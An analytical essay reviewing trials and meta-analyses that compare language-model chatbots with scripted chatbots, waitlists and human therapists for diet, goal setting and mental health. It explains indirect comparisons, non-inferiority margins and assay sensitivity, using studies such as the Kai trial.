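The seven-week trial, in May and June 2024, had three groups. The first got the original chatbot, which filled in templates. The second got the same messages rephrased by a language model. The third got rephrased messages plus a counselling feature, in which a second model, trained on thousands of examples of dietary struggles and supportive replies, responded to people's problems with food. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the rephrasing, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the counselling. A company deciding whether to buy the whole package would compare the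 first group with the third.

| Change from first to last week | Templates (26 people) | Rephrased (27) | Rephrased plus counselling (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from calorie goal (percentage points) | 0.6 closer | 1.1 closer | 3.3 closer |
| Distance from sodium goal | 1.1 closer | 9.1 further away | 7.5 closer |
| Distance from sugar goal | 2.6 closer | 0.3 further away | 3.2 further away |
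| Positive mood score | −0.1 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Days of use per week | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

The results follow no consistent pattern. There is no good reason to think rewording a message about salt makes people miss their sodium goal by another nine points, and a swing that large shows how noisy the data are with fewer than 30 people per group.

The team made 33 comparisons between pairs of groups across diet, mood and use of the chatbot. Two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. One favoured counselling over rephrasing alone for keeping to a carbohydrate goal. In the other, people with counselling used the chatbot on more days than people with templates. But the chatbot invited the counselling group to use that feature every Friday, which could easily account for part of an extra day a week. Li and colleagues didn't regard either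 result as good evidence of a benefit.

Before the trial, the team showed pairs of templated and rephrased messages to 20 crowd workers, who preferred the rephrased message about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. But in the trial, where each person saw only one kind of message, the rephrased version didn't noticeably increase use of the chatbot. Preferring one message to another in a side-by-side comparison apparently doesn't mean that people will use a chatbot more.

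The templates may not have been the main problem. All three versions used the same older software to work out what users wanted, and it had trouble with typos, unusual phrasing and dates. In the final survey, 32% of the template group complained about this, compared with 59% of the rephrasing group and 50% of the counselling group. The difference could be due to chance, or fluent replies may lead people to expect a chatbot that understands them, so they write more freely and get stuck more often. Woebot's language model had helped with understanding, where that trial found its clearest gain, while the diet chatbot's model improved only the writing.

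The counselling feature ran on a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, because the team lacked the hardware for a larger one. It had no access to the food diaries, so its advice was often generic. One user objected to being told that snacking can be a way to fuel the body, which doesn't help someone trying to snack less. The team also had to retrain the model during the trial, and the chatbot lost access to the food diaries for a time. The trial was a fair test of this chatbot, but its result is a poor guide to what a strong model with access to the diaries could do.

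### Where a language model clearly beat the script

A larger experiment found an advantage on a narrower task. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked 543 people in Britain to set a personal goal, such as running a marathon, and plan a first action towards it. They ran the experiment in December 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots.

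The simplest chatbot was essentially a form that explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, and asked for one of each. The second was fully scripted and led people through the same task step by step, with fixed examples. The third kept that script but replaced the fixed examples with ones the model wrote for each person. In the fourth, the model gave feedback and didn't move on until the person had supplied everything a good goal needs, such as a date. The fifth combined suggestions and feedback.

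| Chatbot | How specific the goal was (0 to 4) | Quality of the plan (0 to 4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Script | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Script plus generated suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Generated feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| Suggestions and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Moving from the script to generated feedback improved goals by about 0.7 standard deviations and plans by about 1.3, which are large effects. But for plans, the script had already improved on the form by about as much. If the researchers had compared the feedback chatbot only with the form, they would have credited the language model with a 2.44-point improvement in plans, even though the script alone could deliver 1.26 points of it.

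Personalised suggestions added nothing in the cleanest of the comparisons, where only the examples changed. That is disappointing for anyone who expects personalisation to be what makes language models useful. The feedback worked because the chatbot checked people's answers and asked for what was missing.

That also makes the result less surprising than it looks. The raters gave points for a timeframe, a measurable outcome, and a specific time and place for acting, and the feedback chatbot kept asking until it had all of them. A web form with a required date field could have secured some of the same points. But the language model also detected that "this evening" is too vague a cue for a plan. The form couldn't have done that, and a script would need a great many rules to catch every such answer. The experiment shows that a language model can enforce a standard that is hard to check with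 a script.

The experiment ended with the session, so we don't know whether better plans led to more running, but the signs aren't encouraging. With each more elaborate chatbot, people reported a weaker intention to carry out their plan, and their commitment to the goal didn't improve. A chatbot that keeps asking for details may make people more realistic about what they have taken on, or it may just annoy them. Schimpf and colleagues also mention an earlier study, on adopting new technology, in which chatbots with language models did no better than rule-based ones at helping people set goals.

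Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about feedback in *Investigating the Key Success Factors of Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention*, which reports three randomised trials with 326 people. The trials used both retrieval-based chatbots, which pick from prewritten replies, and generative ones to deliver exercises meant to make people happier. Personalised recommendations, conversations that adapted over several turns and immediate feedback all made the exercises more effective. The researchers favoured generative chatbots because their conversations are more natural, but acknowledged that they are harder to control.

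That is probably the most favourable conclusion about well-being in this group of studies, but it concerns the general public. In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) note that none of the participants had a mental disorder, and that Liu's team proposed a hybrid because it had trouble controlling the generative chatbot in complex conversations. The three helpful features aren't unique to language models. A script can also recommend exercises based on a questionnaire and comment on the answers, though less flexibly.

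### When the same people try both versions

If people can't judge a chatbot without something to compare it with, researchers can have each participant use both versions. Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) did this in *Controlled Yet Natural* with Lilobot, a chatbot that plays a bullied child contacting a helpline. Lilobot lets volunteers at the Dutch children's helpline practise alone. Normally a colleague plays the child, which takes a lot of staff time.

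In the scripted version, software matches the trainee's message to one of a list of intentions, such as asking about feelings. The matched intention changes the simulated child's beliefs, such as whether the counsellor can be trusted, and the program then picks a prewritten reply. The hybrid keeps the listed intentions and the changing beliefs but uses a language model to recognise the intention and write the child's words. When a message fits no listed intention, the model improvises a reply, whereas the scripted child gives a stock line about what it wants.

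Thirty-seven people talked to each version for 15 minutes, in random order, and 26 of them preferred the hybrid. Their average attitude to the child, on a scale from −3 to +3, was 0.86 with the hybrid and 0.13 with the script, and they found the hybrid more humanlike. Engagement was high with both, and the difference was too small to be sure of.

This design is efficient because each person serves as their own control. Some people rate all chatbots higher than others do, and these differences cancel out when the same people rate both versions. That is how 37 participants could reveal a preference when 160 in the Woebot trial revealed none. But the contrast between versions may produce part of the result. A fluent conversation seems better after a stiff one than it would on its own, and participants who see both versions can guess that the researchers hope they will prefer one. The design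 is also poorly suited to measuring lasting outcomes, because someone who has learned to counsel a bullied child with the first version can't unlearn it before trying the second.

In this case the researchers didn't measure learning. The participants were graduates from a crowd-working site who rated the child but didn't take a test of their own counselling. A more believable child is presumably better practice, but a helpline would want to know whether its volunteers handled real calls better.

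The hybrid was slow because of limited servers, so the researchers made the scripted version wait 15 to 25 seconds before each reply as well. This kept speed from influencing the ratings, but it also removed one of the script's advantages, since a program that picks a stored sentence can answer almost at once. Ten people complained that the scripted child was slow, and six said the same of the hybrid. A helpline choosing between the two on the same servers would be comparing a slow, natural child with a fast, stilted one, and this experiment didn't test which of those would be better.

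### People used the program more and felt no better

*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest trial of this type, but the trial didn't test a modern language model. Its ethics approval seems to date from 2015, long before ChatGPT. The trial randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to online cognitive behavioural therapy with automatic feedback, the same therapy without it, or a waitlist. The feedback software used 28,718 records from earlier users to respond to what people wrote, with sympathetic messages from an animated character and tips on filling in the exercise. In the version without feedback, the character kept a neutral face and said things like "Uh-huh".

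The design is still a good example of how to test generative systems. The two programs were identical apart from the feedback, and the researchers told both groups only that they would get "the latest technology". The study also had a waitlist group, which none of the trials above had.

The feedback kept more people doing the exercises. Only about half of each group did an exercise in the first week, and by the sixth week the share was a little over 40% with feedback and around 30% without. But depression scores did not differ significantly between the groups. After seven weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.90 with feedback, 7.75 without it and 8.28 on the waitlist. The results were much the same three months later.

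Neither therapy program clearly beat the waitlist. Without that untreated group, the programs' near-identical scores might have suggested that both worked and the feedback was unnecessary. Researchers call a trial's ability to tell an effective option from an ineffective one its assay sensitivity, and this trial didn't demonstrate any for depression. The same therapy package had beaten a waitlist by 0.65 standard deviations in an earlier trial, but this time most participants had mild symptoms and many dropped out early. The result provides little evidence about whether feedback would help people in a program that was working. The Woebot trial has the same weakness, but it is harder to see because that trial had no untreated group.

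So and colleagues also found that people who had received a sympathetic message in the first week had ten times the odds of keeping up the exercises. But nobody could get such a message without doing the first exercise, and people who do the first exercise are more likely to do the second. The randomised comparison, which showed a gap of about ten percentage points in the last week, is a much better guide to the feedback's effect.

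ELIZA, a forerunner of the "Uh-huh" program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. Two British trials used it as the control for MYLO, a scripted program that asks people questions about a problem to help them see it differently. Gaffney and colleagues published the first in 2014, and Bird and colleagues published the second, with 213 participants, in 2018. In the second trial, people found MYLO more helpful, but their distress fell about as much with ELIZA. Either putting a problem into words relieves much of the distress, whatever the program says back, or the distress would have faded anyway. The trial had no untreated group, so it couldn't show which. But it does show, years before anyone tried the comparison with a language model, that people can prefer one program without getting more relief from it.

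### Whether a fair comparison holds the language model back

To find out what a language model adds, researchers have to keep everything else the same. Most of these trials therefore kept the script's structure, so the model did a job designed for a script. It restated a problem, reworded a message about salt, or played a child whose feelings were already set by rules. If language models are mainly useful for things scripts can't do at all, these trials would hardly detect that benefit.

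When the user says they snapped at their boss, the model inside Woebot's structure can describe the problem well and then send them to the exercise on negative thoughts. Without that structure, it might help draft an apology, find out that the real worry is a sick parent, or ask the next day how the conversation with the boss went. It might also give bad advice, or chat for an hour and achieve nothing. A trial of that unstructured chatbot against Woebot's script would compare two different treatments. If the chatbot did better, the trial couldn't show whether the cause was the model's language, the freedom to change the subject, or the extra time spent chatting. A health service choosing between the two products might not care about the cause, but it would still need that trial, because the Woebot result can't replace it.

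Researchers have a safety reason to test the restricted version. Li and colleagues write that a diet chatbot able to answer any question would have been too dangerous for a trial to be allowed. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the Dartmouth team tested a generative therapy chatbot on people with clinical symptoms, with staff reading its replies and stepping in. But this supervision is expensive, and the Dartmouth trial had no group using a scripted chatbot.

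Removing the structure may not improve the product, either. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots built on GPT-4o, which 66 Farsi speakers used for eight days. The first led people through 12 fixed stages of a self-help therapy and kept a memory of earlier conversations. The second had the same therapeutic content in a single long instruction, and the third was close to plain GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, people rated the staged chatbot 3.96 for naturalness, against 3.04 for the second and 3.21 for the third. Its messages were also much shorter, averaging about 230 characters compared with 635 for the third, so talking to it was more like a conversation.

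Telling the unguided model to keep its replies short might remove some of that advantage. The unguided model had the highest average rating for empathy, although that difference could be chance. The team also measured impressions of the chatbots, not changes in health. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a script-like structure must handicap a language model.

Elahimanesh and colleagues compared a structured generative system with a free one, and Campellone and colleagues compared a structured generative system with a script. A trial of all three, run with a current model and long enough for symptoms to change, could measure what the model adds to the script and what it gains or loses without the script's structure.

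## Can separate trials tell us whether generative chatbots beat scripted ones?

Few trials have compared a generative chatbot directly with a scripted one, but dozens have compared one kind or the other with a waitlist, a booklet or ordinary care. Those trials can be used for an indirect comparison, which means checking whether generative chatbots beat their control groups by more than scripted chatbots beat theirs. This method is legitimate in principle, and several reviews have tried something like it, but their results contradict one another.

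### How an indirect comparison works

Suppose one trial tested a generative chatbot against a waitlist, and another tested a scripted chatbot against a waitlist. Nobody compared the two chatbots, but the waitlist can serve as a common reference point:

generative chatbot's lead over the script = its lead over the waitlist − the script's lead over the waitlist

The uncertainties add up instead of cancelling. Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how far it typically strays from the true value by chance, and chance may push one estimate up and the other down. The variances, which are the squares of the standard errors, therefore have to be added:

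standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Subtracting one trial's effect from the other's to compare the chatbots assumes that the trials are alike in everything else that affects the result, such as how ill the participants were, how long the trial lasted and what people on the waitlist did in the meantime. Random assignment makes the groups within a trial alike, but nobody randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. If the generative chatbot's trial recruited patients and the scripted chatbot's trial recruited students, the subtraction mixes the difference between the chatbots with the difference between patients and students.

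The control groups have to match too. In this invented example, they don't:

| Comparison (invented figures) | Standardised mean difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot against waitlist | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Scripted chatbot against booklet | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Booklet against waitlist | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The generative chatbot beat a waitlist by 0.60, while the scripted one beat a booklet by 0.25. Since the booklet is itself 0.30 better than a waitlist, the script would have beaten a waitlist by about 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. That puts the generative chatbot only 0.05 ahead of the script, rather than the 0.35 you would get by ignoring the controls and subtracting 0.25 from 0.60. The standard error is √(0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.21, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.45, so the generative chatbot could be a good deal better or worse than the script.

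The three trials give an imprecise comparison for the number of people they involve. When a trial splits its participants equally, the standard error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of people, so these trials would have needed about 180, 400 and 400 participants to reach their standard errors. A single head-to-head trial with about 95 people would be just as precise, and it wouldn't depend on three sets of participants being alike.

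### Why "scripts work, language models don't" is a misreading

Du and colleagues compared the two kinds of chatbot using 15 studies, nine of scripted chatbots and six of generative ones. Scripted chatbots did better than their controls on depression by 0.266 standard deviations (P = .04), and generative chatbots did better than theirs by 0.407 (P = .17). The P value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if P is below .05.

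The generative chatbots had a larger estimated effect than the scripted ones, but only the scripted ones passed this test. The generative chatbots failed it because only three studies had measured their effect, so the result doesn't show that only scripts work.

| Outcome | Scripted chatbots' lead over controls | Generative chatbots' lead over controls | Difference in favour of generative |
|---|---|---|---|
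| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies | 0.10 (−0.57 to 0.75) |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies | 0.53 (−0.26 to 1.31) |

The team detected no variation beyond chance among the three generative studies of depression. The interval is still very wide, mainly because three studies are too few to show how much results vary between trials, and the statistical method widens the interval greatly to account for that.

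Comparing two effects requires its own test, separate from testing whether each one differs from zero. Du and colleagues ran that test and found no significant difference for either outcome. For depression, however, the interval for that difference includes values in both directions that are larger than the average effect of the scripted chatbots.

The review makes the same mistake when it compares control groups. Scripted chatbots beat "blank" controls, such as waitlists, by 0.288 (P = .047) and self-help books by 0.237 (P = .40). Du and colleagues read this as a sign that scripts work through structured interaction and not just by conveying information. But the two differences are almost the same size, and the second isn't significant because its confidence interval is so wide. Even if scripts really were no better than books, that would be a reason to suspect that most of their benefit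 came from the information.

The two kinds of chatbot also faced different controls. For anxiety, three of the five generative studies used human care as the control, while most of the scripted ones used books or blank controls. The gap of 0.53 is therefore not adjusted for the difference in controls, like the 0.35 in the invented example before allowing for the booklet. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Human care should be harder to beat than a waitlist, yet the generative chatbots' estimated lead was largest against human care, at 0.95, with an interval from −2.22 to 4.12. The "human" category covers psychological help from counsellors, doctors or nurses, so the label is a poor guide to how much help people got.

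### Two reviews that disagree

A larger review, *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026), also found no clear difference between scripted and generative chatbots. It covered 39 randomised trials, of which 31 tested scripted ("retrieval-based") chatbots and eight tested generative ones, including one trial that tested both. Overall, chatbots outperformed their controls by 0.31 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. The effect didn't differ significantly by type of chatbot or control.

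The team rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, mostly because participants knew what they were getting and rated their own symptoms. In an indirect comparison, this bias cancels out only if it is the same size for both kinds of chatbot. It may not be, since people who have heard a lot about ChatGPT could expect more from a generative chatbot than from a menu of prewritten replies.

The generative trials on their own didn't show a significant effect. Sohn and colleagues rightly warn that this may reflect the small number of trials rather than a lack of benefit. They also point out that comparisons between trials are observational, even when every trial was randomised.

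Chatbots' advantage in treating depression varied with whom the trials recruited. It was 0.64 in trials with clinical patients, 0.34 among people with milder symptoms and 0.07 among people recruited without regard to symptoms. The gap between the first and last groups is about twice the average effect of a chatbot. Therabot's trial recruited people with clinical-level symptoms, while many trials of scripted chatbots recruited students, so comparing their published effects could easily make Therabot look better than it is.

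In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pooled 15 randomised trials. They found that generative chatbots reduced distress by 1.24 standard deviations more than their controls did, compared with 0.52 for retrieval-based chatbots, and reported the difference as significant (P = .019).

There are good reasons to prefer the later result. The generative figure came from only four trials, so one unusual trial could change it a lot. One of the four tested Elomia, a chatbot for students in Ukraine, with 82 participants. Without that trial, the average effect across all the chatbots in the review would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.56. The trial also stood out in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a review of trials with young people, where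 excluding it from an analysis of negative mood reduced the measured inconsistency between studies from 83% to zero.

Li and colleagues noticed that two trials, Elomia's and an Egyptian trial of a chatbot for women with breast cancer, had an outsized influence on their average. They wrote that both had tested generative chatbots, which they took as a hint that the technology matters. But their table lists the chatbot in the Egyptian trial as retrieval-based. Leaving out that trial lowered the overall average to 0.53, a larger drop than leaving out Elomia's caused.

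The significance test is also doubtful. A test of whether two groups differ has one degree of freedom, because there is only one difference to test. The review reports two degrees of freedom, which is what statistical software gives when it tests whether both effects are zero. If that is what happened, the P value of .019 shows only that at least one kind of chatbot beat its controls. It would also explain why the review reports a significant difference between chatbots that used voice or several media (0.83) and text-only ones (0.67), a gap that 15 very inconsistent trials could hardly have distinguished from chance.

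Some of the scripted chatbots were also tested against stronger controls. Both trials that used a website tested MYLO, and at least one of them used ELIZA, another chatbot, as the control. The average effect in these two trials was −0.08. A chatbot that scores near zero against another chatbot could still score well against a waitlist, but these results lowered the pooled average for scripted chatbots.

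Even if the gap were real, it would reflect old technology. Elomia ran on the language models GPT-2 (2019) and BERT (2018). Sohn and colleagues searched until October 2025, and half of their generative trials had come out that year. The advantage became harder to see as newer trials arrived, though it should have become easier to see if better models produced much better results.

### Reviewers classify the same chatbots differently

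Sohn and colleagues also disagree with Li and colleagues about which chatbots are generative. XiaoE and XiaoNan are Chinese chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to students with symptoms of depression. Li and colleagues classified XiaoE as generative and XiaoNan as retrieval-based, while Sohn and colleagues did the reverse.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) are two further reviews that add to the confusion. The table includes a third Chinese chatbot, Emohaa.

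| Chatbot | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Sohn and colleagues | Hang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoE | Generative | Generative | Retrieval-based | Both |
| XiaoNan | Retrieval-based | Not included | Generative | Retrieval-based |
| Emohaa | Generative | Hybrid | Both | Generative |

Some of these disagreements are understandable because hybrid systems don't clearly belong to either group, but the disagreements can change the results. Hang and colleagues found that XiaoE and XiaoNan together outperformed their controls by 0.82 for depression, compared with 0.24 for the other chatbots in the review. When a generative group contains only four or eight trials, adding or removing one with an effect that large can shift the group's average considerably.

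Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) classified chatbots differently in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, dividing 29 trials into "rule-based" and "AI-based". Their AI-based group includes chatbots that use machine learning to interpret what people write, even if staff wrote all the replies. This label is misleading too, since many of the "AI-based" chatbots were scripted. Rule-based chatbots did slightly better for depression (0.59 against 0.52) and anxiety (0.33 against 0.16), but neither difference was significant.

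### Why waitlists don't always produce the largest effects

The review of 176 app trials suggested that waitlists are easier to beat than active controls. If so, chatbots should show their largest leads over waitlists, and Feng and colleagues found roughly that. Against active controls, chatbots' effect on overall distress wasn't clearly different from zero, and it was significantly smaller than against information or passive controls such as waitlists.

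For depression, however, Gong and colleagues found a larger lead over active controls (0.60) than over passive ones (0.49). For anxiety, the lead was smaller over active controls (0.18) than over passive ones (0.28). Neither difference was significant. Hang and colleagues found an even stranger pattern for depression, with a lead of 0.49 over active controls, 0.38 over information alone and only 0.20 over waitlists or questionnaires, though these differences could also be due to chance.

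The averages in Hang and colleagues' analysis can't show that waitlists are harder to beat than active treatments, because the chatbots and participants differed along with the controls. XiaoE and XiaoNan account for two of the four active-control trials, and both trials recruited students with depressive symptoms. The trials with waitlists or questionnaires included one of Emohaa in the general population, where there was less depression to relieve.

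A team with a promising chatbot may also be more willing to test it against a strong control, while a team running a first small trial may settle for a waitlist. To measure how much a waitlist inflates an effect, a trial would have to randomly assign people to the chatbot, a waitlist or an active control, so that the same chatbot is compared with both controls in similar participants.

### The trials that reviewers left out

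Zhang and colleagues reviewed generative chatbots, so their paper seems the natural starting point for a service considering replacing its scripted one. They pooled 14 randomised trials and found that generative chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by 0.30 standard deviations more than the controls did, with an interval from just above zero to 0.59.

But the analysis included only trials whose comparison groups did "not have chatbot features". The team left out the positive psychology trials by Liu and colleagues because every control group in them used a chatbot. The rule would also exclude a trial like Woebot's, whatever it measured. Feng and colleagues applied a similar rule, so their review also has no trials comparing one chatbot with another.

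The rule makes sense for the question these teams asked, because averaging trials against a script with trials against a waitlist would produce a number that is hard to interpret, as the MYLO trials show. But the service already has a chatbot, so it needs the trials that the rule removes. A manager who reads only the pooled result would have no reason to suspect that those trials exist.

Zhang and colleagues' average of 0.30 is close to the 0.27 that Du and colleagues found for scripted chatbots and depression, but this doesn't show that the two kinds perform equally well, because Zhang and colleagues combined several outcomes and very different uses of language models. Their trials included Therabot, ChatGPT answering patients' questions about anaesthesia before surgery, and chatbots that helped students practise spoken English. They counted nervousness about speaking English as anxiety,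 along with the symptoms of people with an anxiety disorder.

The results varied accordingly. Zhang and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −0.85 to 1.67, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. Based on these trials, a new generative chatbot could do serious harm, a great deal of good, or very little of either. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that significant positive results were about three and a half times as likely as others to appear among the trials they found, which is another reason not to treat the average as a forecast.

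Reviewers could analyse head-to-head chatbot trials separately, or include them in a network meta-analysis, the method that Furukawa and colleagues used to compare waitlists with no treatment. The network would treat scripted chatbots, generative chatbots, waitlists and booklets as separate conditions. The head-to-head trials would provide direct evidence on the difference between the two kinds of chatbot, and the other trials indirect evidence. If the direct and indirect evidence disagreed, the trials might not be alike enough to combine.

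Such a network would need head-to-head trials that report symptom scores, and the Woebot paper didn't report them. Sohn and colleagues call for trials that compare generative and retrieval-based chatbots with the same session length, number of sessions and conversational purpose. Even a modest trial of that kind could add more to the comparison than another few hundred participants on waitlists.

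## What does a comparison with human professionals show?

A chatbot costs far less per conversation than a therapist, so a developer who tests one against the other usually only needs to show that the chatbot does as well. But finding no difference can mean that the chatbot is as good as the therapist, that too few people took part to reveal a difference, or that neither treatment did any good.

### When a draw shows that the chatbot is good enough

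In the invented trial described earlier, the generative chatbot finished half a point behind the human therapist. Suppose researchers compare only those two and get the same half-point gap. What they can conclude depends on the number of participants:

| People per group (invented figures) | Chatbot's improvement minus therapist's (95% confidence interval) | Could the chatbot be 1.3 points worse? |
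|---|---|---|
| 30 | −3.5 to +2.5 | Yes |
| 100 | −2.2 to +1.2 | Yes |
| 600 | −1.2 to +0.2 | No |

The result in all three trials would be "no significant difference", because every interval includes zero. But with 30 people per group, the chatbot could be 3.5 points worse than the therapist, which is as large as the therapist's entire lead over the waitlist. Smaller trials are more likely to miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that the chatbot and the therapist are equally effective.

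A non-inferiority trial prevents this by setting a margin, and the chatbot passes only if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large or larger. With a margin of 1.3 points, the chatbot passes only in the trial with 600 people per group.

According to the FDA's E10 guideline on control groups, the margin can't be larger than the smallest effect the existing treatment would reliably have compared with a placebo. With a larger margin, a new treatment could pass without having any effect. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin to make sure the new treatment keeps a good share of the old one's benefit. They have to base the margin on the old treatment's advantage over control groups in earlier trials, not on before-and-after improvement.

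For therapy, the margin depends heavily on which earlier results the researchers use. Cuijpers and colleagues' estimates of the effect range from 0.95 standard deviations, against waitlists, to 0.43, against all controls and adjusted for publication bias. With a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the invented trial, half of the smaller estimate gives the margin of 1.3 points. Half of the larger one gives about 2.9 points, and the trial with 100 people per group would then pass too. So a chatbot can "match" a therapist partly because earlier studies compared therapy with waitlists. Even 1.3 points may be too wide, because it is based on an average effect, and under the guideline it should be based on the smallest reliable one.

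Some claims of non-inferiority are published without the statistics needed to check them. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was "noninferior" to a standard therapy group with a clinician. The trial reported neither an effect size nor a significance test, so there was no confidence interval to compare with a non-inferiority margin.

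### Why the trial also needs an untreated group

Even the trial with 600 people per group shows only that the chatbot did nearly as well as the therapist, who may not have helped anyone. The FDA's guideline uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one, which the Japanese feedback trial failed to demonstrate for depression. Without it, a trial designed to show that one treatment is better can miss a real benefit, whereas a non-inferiority trial can make a useless treatment look effective.

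Researchers also have less incentive to run a trial carefully when they hope to find that a chatbot matches a therapist. If half the patients skip their therapy sessions, or most would have recovered anyway, the therapist's results move closer to the chatbot's. Researchers who hope to show that one treatment is better try hard to keep people in treatment and to recruit people whom it can help, because these problems would hide the difference. Sloppy measurement does count against researchers hoping for a match, since it widens the confidence interval.

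Researchers with only two groups can argue that therapy has reliably worked in similar trials and that they ran theirs the same way. The guideline lists depression and anxiety among the conditions where this argument is difficult to make. Effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in trials for these conditions, because people on placebos improve a lot and by varying amounts. The guideline is about drugs, but therapy trials for these conditions have the same problem.

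Adding a third group, untreated or on a placebo, tests whether the trial can detect an effective treatment. If the therapist's patients do better than that group, it can, and a draw between therapist and chatbot is evidence that the chatbot works too. The third group can be smaller than the others, so that fewer people go without treatment. A waitlist is easy to beat, so if therapy doesn't beat it, there is a serious problem with the therapy or the trial.

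### The Kai trial, where group therapy did no better than waiting

Dartmouth's claim that Therabot matched human therapy relied on therapists in other trials. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues compared Kai, an AI platform that people talk to through an ordinary messaging app, with human therapists in the same trial. They randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai (336 students), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waitlist (328).

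The table combines their results with the life satisfaction figures from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The last column is Kai's lead over the waitlist minus its lead over group therapy.

| Outcome after 12 weeks | Kai's lead over group therapy | Kai's lead over the waitlist | Group therapy's implied lead over the waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
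| Anxiety | 2.17 (1.67 to 2.67) | 2.15 (1.65 to 2.65) | −0.02 |
| Well-being | 5.72 (2.71 to 8.73) | 9.16 (6.14 to 12.18) | 3.44 |
| Life satisfaction | 1.19 (0.23 to 2.14) | 2.58 (1.62 to 3.54) | 1.39 |

After 12 weeks of group therapy, students had about the same level of anxiety as they would have had on the waitlist. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) also reports that the two groups did not differ significantly. The published intervals suggest that the true difference is unlikely to be much more than half a point in either direction.

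Kai beat psychologists by 2.17 points, which is roughly Kai's whole effect, because the psychologists' treatment did nothing for anxiety. Without the waitlist, readers would see only the 2.17-point advantage, with 667 participants and a narrow confidence interval. Most would assume that the therapy had its usual benefit and that Kai delivered all of it plus another 2.17 points.

According to the FDA's guideline, beating an active control is good evidence that a treatment works, unless the control does harm. But it shows that the treatment is better than the control only if the right patients got the control in the right dose. The two-group trial would therefore have correctly shown that Kai helped, but it would have been misleading about what Kai had outperformed.

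A tie would have been more dangerous, because a useless Kai would have tied with group therapy on anxiety, with an interval of about half a point on each side. In a non-inferiority trial with a margin of one point, that result would have led to the conclusion that Kai was as good as psychologists.

An insensitive trial can't explain group therapy's failure, because the same questionnaire detected a two-point difference between Kai and the waitlist. Students knew which group they were in and rated themselves, so some of Kai's advantage may come from hope or enthusiasm for something new. But hope alone did little for the students who got a psychologist.

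Two points on a 21-point questionnaire may not matter to anyone. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it wasn't clear whether people actually felt less anxious or depressed. The recovery rates in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* look far more impressive. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% no longer had them after using Kai, compared with 14.4% after group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. The two sets of figures are compatible if many students started just above the cut-off, where a small improvement counts as recovery, or if the most anxious students improved much more than the rest.

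### Depression and trauma symptoms in the same trial

On depression, Kai did better than the waitlist by 1.99 points (1.35 to 2.63) but did not differ significantly from group therapy after statistical adjustment. The Washington Times incorrectly reported that Kai had done better than group therapy on depression as well.

HCPLive described the depression outcomes of Kai and group therapy as "similar". *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, predicted that Kai would be "comparable to or exceed" therapy but set no margin for "comparable", so it is hard to treat the result as a demonstration of non-inferiority. If the two were equal, group therapy must have beaten the waitlist by about two points on depression but had no effect on anxiety, which would be odd for a treatment that taught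 general coping skills. Group therapy's depression outcome may well have fallen between Kai's and the waitlist's.

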